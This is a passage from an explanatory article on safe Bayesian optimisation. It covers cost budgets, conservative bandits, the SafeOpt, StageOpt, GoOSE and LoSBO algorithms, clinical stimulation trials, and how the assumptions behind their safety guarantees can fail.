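where the designer chooses the function c. They tested the idea on a detailed simulation of a cooling system, in which the refrigerant leaving the compressor should stay below 331 K, or about 58 °C. Hotter refrigerant breaks down the oil and wears out the machine, but a small, brief excess does little damage. They therefore set the charge at the square of the excess. With a budget of 10, the search could run one degree too hot ten times, or three degrees too hot once.

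Before each trial, the method estimates the chance that a setting would exceed the remaining budget, and rules the setting out if that chance is too high. This turns the limit on the total into a limit on each trial, which tightens as the search uses up the budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of limit are equivalent in reinforcement learning.

After 20 trials with a budget of 10, the method had cut power use by about 9% compared with the best of the initial safe settings. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation exceeded the same budget more than tenfold, and safe Bayesian optimisation improved much more slowly. Permission to fail explains only part of the new method's advantage, because it also beat safe Bayesian optimisation with a budget of zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that safe Bayesian optimisation wastes trials enlarging the safe set where this does not help the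 search. Raising the budget to 20 brought little further gain. These results come from one simulated machine, in which a few minutes of overheating do almost no harm.

An experimenter can also limit the proportion of trials that fail. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that guarantees a chosen failure rate without any assumptions about the safety function. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) explains how such methods work. The search becomes more cautious after each failure and slightly less cautious after each success. At a target rate of 5%, it takes 19 successes to offset one failure.

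The method needs no assumptions because it learns from its own failures, so its target failure rate cannot be zero. The number of failures also grows with the length of the search. A 5% target allows 5 failures in 100 trials and 50 in 1,000. This may be acceptable for stimulator settings that are briefly uncomfortable, but not for doses that could destroy a patient's liver.

### Keeping close to the standard option

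A conservative bandit method compares the running total of benefits with what the standard option would have produced. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a manager who wants to try new designs for a company's web page but cannot let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level, which means α is 0.1 in the formula. The condition has to hold after every round because later profits may come too late to pay the company's bills.

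The method allows an experiment only when past earnings have built up enough surplus to cover the worst result. If the old page earns 10 a round and the company needs an average of 9, each round with the old page adds 1 to the surplus. A new page could earn nothing, which would reduce the surplus by 9, so the manager has to run the old page for nine rounds before the first experiment. If the new page earns 12, it adds 3 to the surplus, and the next experiment can come sooner.

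The algorithm of Wu and colleagues uses a pessimistic estimate of the balance because the true earnings of the new pages are unknown. It experiments when the estimate would stay at zero or above, and otherwise returns to the old page. Wu and colleagues proved that this loses less than saving up the whole reserve before experimenting. They also showed that requiring the condition only at the end of the period, instead of after every round, would not allow a better guarantee on regret.

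For medical use, the condition has the same weakness as regret, because enough ordinary good results can offset a catastrophe. In the earlier stimulator example, with α at 0.1, each use of the familiar setting (0.9 points) adds 0.09 to the allowed shortfall, so after 232 uses the condition permits a seizure (−20). *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) describes α as the weight placed on safety in exploration, with smaller values being stricter, but the condition protects only the running total. That is reasonable for revenue, since a dollar earned in one round replaces a dollar lost in another, but good results in other rounds don't undo an injury.

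### A treatment that endangers an identifiable few

Averages and failure rates are least reliable when the harm falls on a small group. Suppose 4% of patients have impaired kidneys, and a standard dose gives them a mean toxicity of 1.6, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. The standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups and the limit is 1.0.

The average over all patients is about 0.74, well within the limit. With δ at 5%, the realised-cost condition also holds for a patient picked at random, because only 4.1% of patients exceed the limit. A trial of 100 patients would stay within a budget of five failures about three times in four. Yet almost every patient with impaired kidneys exceeds the limit. The cookie company's 95% rule has the same flaw, which would matter if the other 5% were allergic to an ingredient.

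The remedy is to require P(Cₜ ≤ h) ≥ 1 − δ separately for each kind of patient. Dragazis and Pacchiano do this by making the condition depend on the patient's measurements, and they give impaired kidney function as a reason to lower the dose. With the numbers above and toxicity again proportional to dose, patients with impaired kidneys would get 57% of the standard dose and everyone else could get the full dose.

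This protection depends on someone measuring kidney function and including it in the model. Even then, there is a 44% chance that the first 20 patients will include nobody with impaired kidneys. The method would then have to estimate the risk to such patients using data from people with healthy kidneys and an assumption about how toxicity changes as kidney function declines. Excluding patients with impaired kidneys would protect them during the trial, but their doctors would not know what dose to give them afterwards.

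If nobody can tell in advance who is vulnerable, the only way to keep the risk at 5% for every patient is to give everyone the lower dose. Then 96% of patients would lose some benefit to protect the vulnerable 4%. Choosing δ doesn't settle whether that is fair, because the same overall failure rate can describe a small risk for everyone or near-certain harm for a few.

### Who sets the threshold

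All six conditions depend on numbers someone has to choose. Gelbart and colleagues let the user choose the tolerances, and Xu and colleagues let the designer choose the temperature limit, the budget and the charge for exceeding the limit. A company that tunes its own compressor also pays for the repairs, so it has good reason to choose carefully. In medicine, the people who choose the limit are usually not the ones at risk. In cancer trials, for example, investigators set a target rate of severe side effects for patients. Patients can sometimes set the limit themselves, as when they tell a clinician that the stimulation is too strong.

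What a trial measures, and when, matters as much as the numerical limit it sets. Fialuridine would have met a limit on visible liver damage after four weeks, because its harm appeared later.

A strict threshold is also a crude description of what people care about. Gelbart and colleagues point out that it amounts to a utility that is constant on the acceptable side and minus infinity on the other. With a limit of 1.0, toxicities of 0.10 and 0.99 count as equally good, and 1.01 counts as infinitely bad. This is an argument for folding benefit and harm into a single score, such as

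benefit − λ × harm,

where λ is the amount of benefit that makes up for one unit of harm.

The choice of λ then replaces the choice of threshold. Suppose one treatment has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 0.5, while another has a benefit of 20 and a harm of 1.5. The stronger treatment scores higher if λ is below 10, and the milder one does if λ is above 10. An analyst who sets λ at 5 has therefore accepted a harm of 1.5 without having to defend it as a limit. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, note that such weights are usually hard to fix in advance. Their design for online product tests judges each option by its worst measure, so high revenue cannot make up for poor safety.

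The single score has the same weakness as the average-cost condition. Wachi and colleagues show that its average is the average benefit combined with λ times the average harm, so one injury of size 100 counts the same as a hundred injuries of size 1. This relationship is also why many algorithms use a single score to handle an average-cost limit.

Stenger and colleagues describe multi-objective optimisation, which avoids choosing weights or thresholds beforehand. It looks for all the settings that no other setting beats on every measure. The clinician can see the trade-offs between these settings before picking one, but by then patients have already undergone the trials that revealed the harmful settings.

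## Growing a region of settings known to be safe

A clinician needs evidence that a setting is safe before trying it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, infers this from results at nearby settings. If a patient is very comfortable at 1 mA, and comfort cannot fall quickly as the current rises, then slightly more than 1 mA must be acceptable too. A good result at that higher current can justify trying a still higher one, so the search spreads outwards from settings already known to be safe.

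The original algorithm used one function as both the objective and the safety function, so a treatment counted as unsafe when its benefit was too low. A stimulator needs two functions, because the current that gives the most relief may also hurt. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended SafeOpt to any number of safety functions separate from the objective. The steps below follow that version.

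Suppose a patient scores comfort in points, and the score must stay at or above 5. A setting x is safe when its comfort score g(x) ≥ h, with h = 5. The clinician assumes that comfort can change by at most L = 2 points per milliamp, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The stimulator moves in steps of 0.1 mA.

### Certifying a neighbouring setting

The search begins with an initial safe set, which someone has to supply. The set needs only one setting, which need not work well. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often get a safe but poor starting point for a robot from a simulation or from experience. In the example, the initial safe set is 1 mA, which the clinician knows the patient can tolerate.

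SafeOpt then needs confidence bounds on comfort. Suppose the Gaussian process starts with a predicted comfort of 5 at every current and a standard deviation of 2, so an untested current is as likely to be unsafe as safe. It uses the same correlation formula as the earlier relief example, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The patient rates comfort at 1 mA as 8.4. With a margin of two standard deviations on each side, comfort at 1 mA now lies between 8.0 and 8.8. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the lower bound at a setting can rise but never fall.

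A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lower bound on comfort at x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. The lower bound of 8 at 1 mA certifies every current up to 2.5 mA, because 8 − 2 × 1.5 = 5. At 2.6 mA the calculation gives 4.8, so that current stays out of bounds.

Now suppose the patient tries 2.5 mA and rates it 6.4, which gives a lower bound of 6. Currents up to 3.0 mA are then certified as safe. The patient next tries 3.0 mA and rates it 5.6, which gives a lower bound of 5.2 and extends the certified range only to 3.1 mA.

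Each step is the spare comfort divided by L, so the steps shrink from 1.5 mA to 0.5 and then 0.1 as the search nears the threshold. The search is also slower than this patient requires, because the rule has to allow for comfort falling by 2 points per milliamp, while it fell by only 1.4 between 1 and 3 mA. Setting L too high wastes trials, but setting it too low can lead the rule to certify a painful current as safe.

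The proof of safety in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* comes down to three inequalities:

h ≤ ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≤ g(x′).

The first is the certification rule. The second holds if the true comfort at x is at least its lower bound, and the third holds if comfort never changes faster than L allows. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm picks among the certified settings, so researchers can change that part without weakening the safety guarantee, and later versions have done so.

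Users often have no reliable value for L. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore recommend a practical version that certifies a setting only if the Gaussian process's lower bound for that setting is at or above the threshold. After the first trial in the example, this rule certifies currents only up to 1.3 mA instead of 2.5 mA. The kernel in the example lets comfort change quickly with current, so the model's uncertainty rises quickly away from 1 mA. If comfort stayed correlated over five times the distance, the rule would certify currents up to 2.8 mA from the same score. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about the kernel instead of one about the steepest slope. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that this version is still safe if the confidence bounds are right, but they could no longer prove that the search eventually covers every setting it could safely reach.

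### Choosing the next trial

Any certified setting would be acceptable to try, but the clinician would learn nothing useful from many of them, so SafeOpt considers only two kinds. A possible expander is a setting where a good enough result would allow another setting to be certified. SafeOpt finds these by repeating the certification calculation with the upper bound on comfort instead of the lower one. A possible maximiser is a setting that could still be the best, because the upper bound on its relief is at least as high as the highest lower bound on relief in the safe set.

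The table shows four of the certified currents after the first trial. The comfort bounds come from the Gaussian process in the example, and the relief bounds are invented.

| Current | Comfort | Relief | Highest current a good result could certify | Possible expander | Possible maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mA | 1.7 to 9.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 | 2.4 mA | No | No |
| 1.0 mA | 8.0 to 8.8 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.9 mA | Yes | Yes |
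| 2.0 mA | 1.5 to 9.4 | 0.5 to 6.5 | 4.2 mA | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 mA | 1.0 to 9.0 | 0.5 to 7.5 | 4.5 mA | Yes | Yes |

The model alone cannot rule out a comfort as low as 1.0 at 2.5 mA. The clinician may try that current only because the limit on the slope rules out a comfort below 5.

SafeOpt tries the possible expander or possible maximiser with the widest interval for any of the functions. In the table this is 2.5 mA, where comfort is uncertain by 8 points. After the trial, the algorithm recalculates all the bounds and repeats the process. It can stop once every remaining interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy, ε. It then recommends the setting with the highest lower bound on relief.

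The trial at 2.5 mA removes 1.0 mA from consideration. If relief at 2.5 mA is at least 4, then 1.0 mA cannot be the best setting, because relief there is at most 3. Testing 1.0 mA cannot enlarge the safe set either, because even the best possible result would certify settings only up to 2.9 mA, and the set already extends to 3.0 mA. SafeOpt next tests about 1.7 mA, before trying 3.0 mA, because comfort is now most uncertain there, halfway between the two tested currents. That trial certifies no new settings in this example.

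A simpler rule applies the upper confidence bound from ordinary Bayesian optimisation only within the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with this rule on 100 random functions, using 100 different safe starting points for each. The simpler rule had higher regret on average because it sometimes got stuck when it did not select low-benefit settings at the edge of the safe set, even though better settings lay just beyond them. If relief dipped between 2.5 and 3.0 mA before rising again, the simpler rule might never test 3.0 mA.

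The advantage was smaller on real data. Sui and colleagues fitted a model to records of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations, and set a minimum muscle response as the safety threshold. SafeOpt and the simpler rule both explored a large part of the region they could safely reach, and their average responses were nearly the same. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation soon tried settings that fell below the threshold.

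The same thing happened with film recommendations, where the threshold was the average of all ratings. For a viewer who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt moved on to *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the viewer rated above the threshold. The unrestricted search's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. Over many viewers, though, SafeOpt occasionally recommended a film below the threshold. Film ratings need not satisfy its smoothness assumptions.

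### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues proved two statements that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting the algorithm tries is safe. And after a finite number of trials, the setting it recommends is within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The proof needs all of the following:

- The set of possible settings is finite.
- The initial safe set contains at least one setting, and every setting in it really is safe.
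- The safety function never changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
- The RKHS norm of each function, its complexity relative to the chosen kernel, is no greater than a known limit, B.
- Measurement errors average zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and never exceed a known size.
- The width of the confidence bounds follows a formula given with the proof.
- The functions stay the same during the search, and one trial does not change the response to the next.

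Later work has changed some items on this list. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow any noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) changes the treatment of noise further, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates the uncertainty differently. Both papers still use SafeOpt's safe set, expanders and maximisers, and still require an initial safe set.

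The probability in the guarantee covers the whole run, so with δ at 5% there is at most a 5% chance that any trial is unsafe, however long the search lasts. The chance comes from noise in the measurements, not from the choice of patient. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the guarantee would hold even if an adversary picked the function, as long as it stayed within the limit B. The guarantee does not apply to a patient whose comfort changes more abruptly than that limit allows. It also covers only the true value of the safety function, the second condition in the earlier table, so the comfort a patient feels at a given moment can still dip below 5.

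To hold over a whole run, the confidence bounds have to be wide. Berkenkamp and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ measures the noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the functions. Suppose the Gaussian process has a prior standard deviation of 1, B is 1, σ is 0.5, γ is 5 and δ is 5%. The bounds must then extend seven standard deviations each way. In their own experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used two. They describe a constant multiplier as roughly a limit on the risk of each trial instead of the whole run.

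The promise about finding a good setting is weaker in practice than the one about safety. The number of trials that the proof allows for is roughly

C(N + 1)βγ / ε²,

where N is the number of settings the search can safely reach, β is the square of the multiplier, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. With the same values, 34 reachable settings and an accuracy of 0.5, this comes to about 170,000 trials. Even that is too low, because γ would grow well beyond 5 over so many measurements. Actual searches take tens or hundreds of trials. The formula proves that the search will end, but a clinician cannot use it to plan a course of treatment.

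### Settings the search can never reach

The guarantee compares the final setting with the best one the search could safely reach, which may be much worse than the best setting overall. Sui and colleagues define the reachable region by imagining that the user knows the safety function to within ε at every setting in the safe set. The certification rule then adds every setting x′ that satisfies

g(x) − ε − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

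for some x in the set. Applying the rule to the enlarged set adds more settings, and so on until nothing changes. The reachable optimum is the best setting in the final region. No algorithm with the same information could certify anything outside it.

The search therefore never finds a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap. Suppose the clinician keeps the current at 2 mA but can steer it along the electrode. The patient is comfortable when the current is centred between 0 and 1.5 mm. Between 1.5 and 2.5 mm it spreads into nearby nerve fibres and makes the face muscles contract painfully. Beyond 2.5 mm the patient is comfortable again, and relief is greatest. A search that starts at 0 mm will stop just short of 1.5 mm and recommend the best position it has found, with no sign in its results that a better one exists.

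The search may be able to cross the gap if it can also vary the current. At 0.5 mA, the stimulation might be too weak to affect the nerve fibres from any position. The search could then lower the current, move to 3 mm and raise the current again, certifying every setting along the way. If the clinician concluded from another patient's records that 3 mm was safe, the search could also grow a separate region from that second starting point. Otherwise, crossing the gap requires something outside the method, such as a backup controller that can step in before a machine is damaged.

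The search can also stop when the settings ahead are safe. Suppose comfort stays at 5.1 from 3 mA to 5 mA. Every current in that range is safe, but certifying the next 0.1 mA requires 0.2 points of spare comfort and only 0.1 is available, so the search stops just as it would at a painful gap. Coarser steps make the problem worse. If the stimulator moved in steps of 0.5 mA, each new step would require a full point of spare comfort, and the search in the main example would end at 3.0 mA.

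### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt chooses between trials that could expand the safe set and trials that could find the best setting by comparing the widths of their intervals. This comparison makes sense only if the functions have similar scales. If relief ran from 0 to 100 and comfort from 0 to 10, relief would almost always have the wider interval, so the search would rarely choose a trial to learn about comfort. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties.

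StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoids the comparison by splitting the search into two stages. In the first, it tries only possible expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain, until the safe set stops growing or the time for this stage runs out. In the second, it runs an ordinary optimiser inside the safe set. It uses the same certification rule as SafeOpt.

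For the stimulator, the clinician would map comfort up to about 3.1 mA or slightly beyond in the first stage, then look for the most relief within that range in the second. The clinician would need to ask only about comfort during the first stage, which helps when relief is slow or awkward to measure. However, the patient would spend that whole stage on settings chosen without regard to relief. If treatment ended early, the clinician might still know little about which settings work, despite having learned a great deal about the patient's tolerance.

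In simulations with one or three safety functions, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The two behaved similarly for the first 40 of the 100 trials. The paper also tested the constrained method of Gelbart and colleagues from the cookie example. When a 10% limit on the risk for the whole run was divided equally among the 100 trials, that method was too cautious to find the best setting.

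### Exploring only where the optimiser needs it

StageOpt and SafeOpt are both designed to map the whole edge of the reachable region, although the best setting may be far from it. If relief peaks at 1.7 mA, there is little reason to find out whether the patient can tolerate 3.1 or 3.2 mA. Trials at the edge are also the least comfortable and the first to cause harm if an assumption is wrong.

In 2019, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed a remedy called GoOSE in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. GoOSE is an add-on for an optimiser that has no safety rule of its own. It keeps two versions of the safe set. The pessimistic set contains the settings that the lower bounds certify. The optimistic set contains every setting that further trials might still certify, calculated from the upper bounds with an allowance for ε.

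The optimiser may suggest any setting in the optimistic set. If the suggestion is also in the pessimistic set, the trial goes ahead. If not, GoOSE holds it back and tries certified settings that could help show whether it is safe. Suppose the optimiser suggests 3.3 mA after the trial at 3.0, where comfort lies between 5.2 and 6.0. A true comfort of 6.0 would certify currents up to 3.5 mA, so 3.3 could still prove safe. GoOSE gathers more evidence at currents such as 3.0 and 3.1. If the lower bounds rise far enough, the patient can try 3.3 mA. If the upper bounds fall until no certified setting could lead to 3.3 mA, GoOSE removes it from the optimistic set and the optimiser has to suggest something else.

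GoOSE has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt, and in the worst case it may also explore the whole reachable region. How many trials it saves depends on the optimiser. An optimiser that keeps suggesting high currents because their effect is unknown will still draw the search towards the limit of comfort. But the trials near that limit stop once the results make it unlikely that higher currents give more relief.

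Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on random functions with one and two variables, and its average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's. The difference was larger with two variables, where the edge of the safe region is a curve instead of a couple of points and takes longer to map. They used the same function for the objective and the safety limit, so these tests do not cover cases like the stimulator, where relief and comfort can conflict.

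They also simulated a rover looking for a safe route across real Martian terrain, without driving up slopes that were too steep. GoOSE found its first route with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier method that explored without regard to the destination. GoOSE did not minimise the distance driven, and a method designed to keep travel short drove much less, but that method is not guaranteed to find a route when one exists.

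### Trials on patients

StageOpt was used to choose spinal cord stimulation for a tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain grip. In each of 564 trials over ten weeks, the algorithm chose which electrodes to use from an implanted array of 32. The researchers adjusted the frequency and strength of the pulses separately, by testing every combination within a narrow range. The algorithm learned about benefit from comparisons between each pattern and the previous one, but safety readings were still numerical because the certification rule requires them.

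The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern in 564 trials. The safe set grew for most of the first 300 to 400 trials, after which the physicians were confident that it covered the whole safe region. After about 400 trials, the algorithm's patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

The safety result is encouraging, but all 564 trials involved one patient's spinal cord and the same model, so they give little information about the risk to anyone else. The narrow range of pulse strengths probably also helped keep the trials safe. The study shows that the algorithm could choose safely among electrode patterns, but not that it could safely find the limit on strength, which is the task in the stimulator example.

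The evidence of benefit is weaker. The study had no comparable patient whose settings the physicians continued to choose. StageOpt also assumes that the patient's response does not change over time, which the paper acknowledges rules out any improvement during treatment. At 56 trials a week, the 400th trial came in the eighth week of a rehabilitation programme intended to improve the patient's grip, so part of the apparent gain could be due to recovery or practice. The paper plots the physicians' best pattern as a constant level. Alternating that pattern with the algorithm's top-ranked pattern in the final sessions, without telling the patient which was which, would have been a simple way to separate the effect of the algorithm's settings from that of recovery or practice.

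A later study had more patients and let the algorithm find the limit on strength. Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested an automatic system on people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, the patients reported side effects, and a computer changed the settings. For seven patients, the system used a version of SafeOpt to discover how strong the stimulation could be. It started at 1 volt on each of four electrode contacts, moved in steps of 0.2 volts and could go no higher than 5. (The similarly named *SAFE-OPT* (2024) presents a separate algorithm for deep brain stimulation.)

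The threshold in this study excluded only severe side effects, so the certification rule alone would have permitted moderate ones. Sarikhani and colleagues had no reliable Lipschitz constant and certified settings from the Gaussian process alone. Because this version can expand the safe region quickly, they added a cap on each increase. While the system was testing single contacts, it could raise the voltage by at most 1 volt if the patient had no side effects on that contact, and by at most 0.5 volts after a mild side effect. After a moderate or severe one, it made no further increases on that contact.

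On average, the search took only two or three more trials than in the phase where a clinician had set the upper limits beforehand. The best automatic setting reduced tremor about as much as the patient's usual one, which clinicians had worked out over earlier visits. Three of the seven patients preferred the automatic setting, one preferred the usual one, and three had no preference. Seven patients are too few to rule out a worthwhile difference in either direction.

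It is hard to say how much protection the algorithm gave, because the cap would have limited the next increase based on the patient's worst side effect so far, whatever the Gaussian process predicted. A careful clinician could follow the same rule without a computer. A study would have to compare the full system with the cap alone to measure what the statistical model adds.

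## What the guarantees assume and how they fail

SafeOpt's guarantee is the conclusion of an argument. For the stimulator, the argument has five premises:

1. The patient can tolerate the starting current of 1 mA.
2. Comfort never changes by more than 2 points per milliamp.
3. Errors in the patient's ratings average zero and are no larger than the clinician assumes.
4. The confidence bounds are wide enough to contain the true comfort at every current, throughout the search.
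5. The patient's response to a given current stays the same.

If all five assumptions hold, every current the patient tries has a true comfort of at least 5. The guarantee can fail only if an assumption is false, but in a clinic any of them can be, and the search may give no warning until a patient is hurt.

### A steeper slope than expected

After the trial at 2.5 mA, the lower bound on comfort there was 6, and SafeOpt certified currents up to 3.0 mA. Suppose that beyond 2.5 mA the current starts to reach a nearby nerve, and comfort falls by 6 points per milliamp instead of 2. Comfort at 3.0 mA can then be as low as

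6 − 6 × 0.5 = 3,

which is two points below the limit.

There was no sign of this in the earlier trials. The ratings fell from 8.4 at 1 mA to 6.4 at 2.5 mA, or about 1.3 points per milliamp, so an assumed limit of 2 points per milliamp looked cautious. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that responses to treatment are often more sensitive near a safety limit. Slopes measured in the comfortable range may therefore understate the slope near that limit.

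The original certification rule doesn't correct the error after the bad trial either. It still certifies 3.0 mA based on the result at 2.5 mA, where the lower bound is still 6, whatever the patient reports at 3.0 mA. The clinician has to notice that comfort has dropped by about 3 points over 0.5 mA, when the assumed slope allows a drop of only 1, and stop the search.

With a Lipschitz constant of 6, the trial at 2.5 mA would have certified currents only up to 2.6 mA, and the patient would have been safe. But the clinician had no particular reason to choose 6 instead of 4 or 20.

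### The starting point, the ratings and changes over time

SafeOpt assumes that every setting in the initial safe set is safe. If a clinician starts at 1 mA because the patient tolerated it last month, but the electrode has since moved, the first trial may itself be harmful. Simulations are little help in assessing this risk, because researchers can pick starting points they already know to be safe. The assumption is most believable when the patient or machine has been on the starting setting right up to the day of the first trial.

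Averaging many ratings reduces random error, but it does not correct a consistent bias. Suppose a patient who dislikes complaining always rates comfort one point too high. If the average rating at 2.5 mA is 6.4, true comfort is 5.4, and comfort at 3.0 mA could be as low as 4.4 even if the slope never exceeds 2 points per mA.

Responses also change, for example as a dose of medication wears off. If comfort drops by 1.5 points at every current, the rating at 2.5 mA falls from 6.4 to 4.9, below the limit. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has ever found, so its lower bound at 2.5 mA stays at 6. The clinician could discard the old ratings and start again from a low current, but would first have to notice the change.

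### Bounds that are too narrow

The fourth premise concerns β, the number of standard deviations that the confidence bounds extend on each side of the prediction. The theory sets β to the bound on the function's RKHS norm plus a noise term, but in practice people pick a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of did this, usually with a value between 2 and 4.

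To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β at 2, the bounds failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the bounds must have failed most of the time for some functions and rarely for others.

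A wrong bound causes no harm if the search never relies on it, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the Lipschitz constant slightly above each function's true steepest slope and started from safe settings. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β at 2 tried at least one unsafe setting. None did when they calculated β from the theory, with the correct norm of 10 and an allowed risk of 1%. But 1,338 runs did when they set the norm too low, at 2.5.

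These counts match the results for the worst of the 100 functions. The averages are much lower:

| How the width was set | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Runs with an unsafe trial (worst function) | Runs that never got started | Share of possible benefit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set at 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
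| Norm set at 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set at 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The last column shows how far the final setting got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

The guarantee has to hold for each function separately. With the norm set at 2.5, the average risk is 0.86%, below the 1% the researchers allowed, but a patient whose response resembled the worst function would face 13 times the allowed risk. Someone who looked only at the total across many patients would miss this failure and conclude that the method worked.

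The correct β in these tests was more than 10, at least five times the value usually used as a shortcut. The shortcut value still kept 96% of runs safe, because the theory covers the worst function of a given complexity and most functions are much easier to handle safely. This may be why so many applications report no violations with β at 2 or 3. It also means that the absence of violations in earlier patients is weak evidence that the next patient will be safe.

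The wider bounds needed for a valid guarantee restrict the search, as the stimulator example shows. After the rating of 8.4 at 1 mA, the standard deviation there is about 0.2. With β at 2, the lower bound is 8.0 and the rule certifies currents up to 2.5 mA. With β at 10, the lower bound is 6.4 and the certified range ends at 1.7 mA. With β at 20, the lower bound falls below 5, and the search cannot leave its starting current. The same thing happened in nearly a third of the simulated runs with the correct norm, and in two-thirds when the norm was twice as high as necessary.

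A wrong kernel can also invalidate the bounds. Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a kernel whose correlations extended four times too far. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the rate for the worst function cannot be lower than the average, but both are far above 1%. Stenger and colleagues mention a 2019 study that also reported violations caused by wrong model settings.

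### Why the right norm is so hard to find

All this would be easy to fix if the clinician could look up the right norm. The RKHS norm measures how sharply a function bends relative to the chosen kernel. With the kernel in the stimulator example, the smoothest curve that drops from one standard deviation above average to one below over 1 mA has a norm of 1.5. If the same drop takes 0.1 mA, the norm is 10. If the clinician switches to a kernel whose correlations extend five times as far, the norm for the 1 mA drop rises from 1.5 to 5.1, even though the patient hasn't changed.

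A neurologist may know from experience how quickly patients become uncomfortable as the current rises, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn such knowledge into an upper limit on the norm, except in trivial cases. The preprint of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known formulas for the norm. In one, the norm is a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillations. Others approximate it from the function's exact values at many points, but in general these give only lower limits.

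Measurements give only a lower bound on the norm. The smoothest curve through the measured points has the lowest norm that fits them, but the true curve may have a higher norm because of a cliff between two points or just beyond the last one. To rule out a cliff between 2.5 and 3.0 mA, the clinician would have to test currents in that range on the patient, but needs to know the norm to tell whether those tests are safe. Estimating the Lipschitz constant by experiment is circular for the same reason.

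A very large value also fails because it stops the search, as the table shows. And nobody can tell which values are large without some idea of what norms are typical.

Two recent papers try to estimate the norm anyway. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate it from the data during the search and give statistical guarantees for the estimate. They tested the method in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. But *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* points out that such guarantees hold on average over a random family of functions. The guarantees can fail for an unusual patient, as the average in the table did.

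*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates a function's norm by fitting curves through its values on finer and finer grids. The norm of the fitted curve rises with each grid and gradually levels off, and the method estimates its limit from this pattern. The method has a proper mathematical basis, but it needs noise-free values from points that are all safe to evaluate. It therefore suits a function that a computer can calculate offline, such as the output of an existing control program, but not a patient's response to treatment.

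### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the norm at all. In their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), a result y at setting x certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error, and L, d and h have the same meaning as before. With E at 0.4 points, the stimulator search goes exactly as it did under SafeOpt.

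The proof follows SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the statistical lower bound. The true value g(x) is at least y − E, because the error is never larger than E, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If the initial settings are safe, every setting added later is safe too. If the premises hold, the probability of an unsafe trial is zero, rather than at most δ.

In LoSBO, the Gaussian process only helps choose among certified settings. A poorly chosen kernel or β can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one, so the user can adjust both during the search. In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the possible benefit, more than any version of SafeOpt in the table. However, LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues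 suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some cases, though they did not encounter one.

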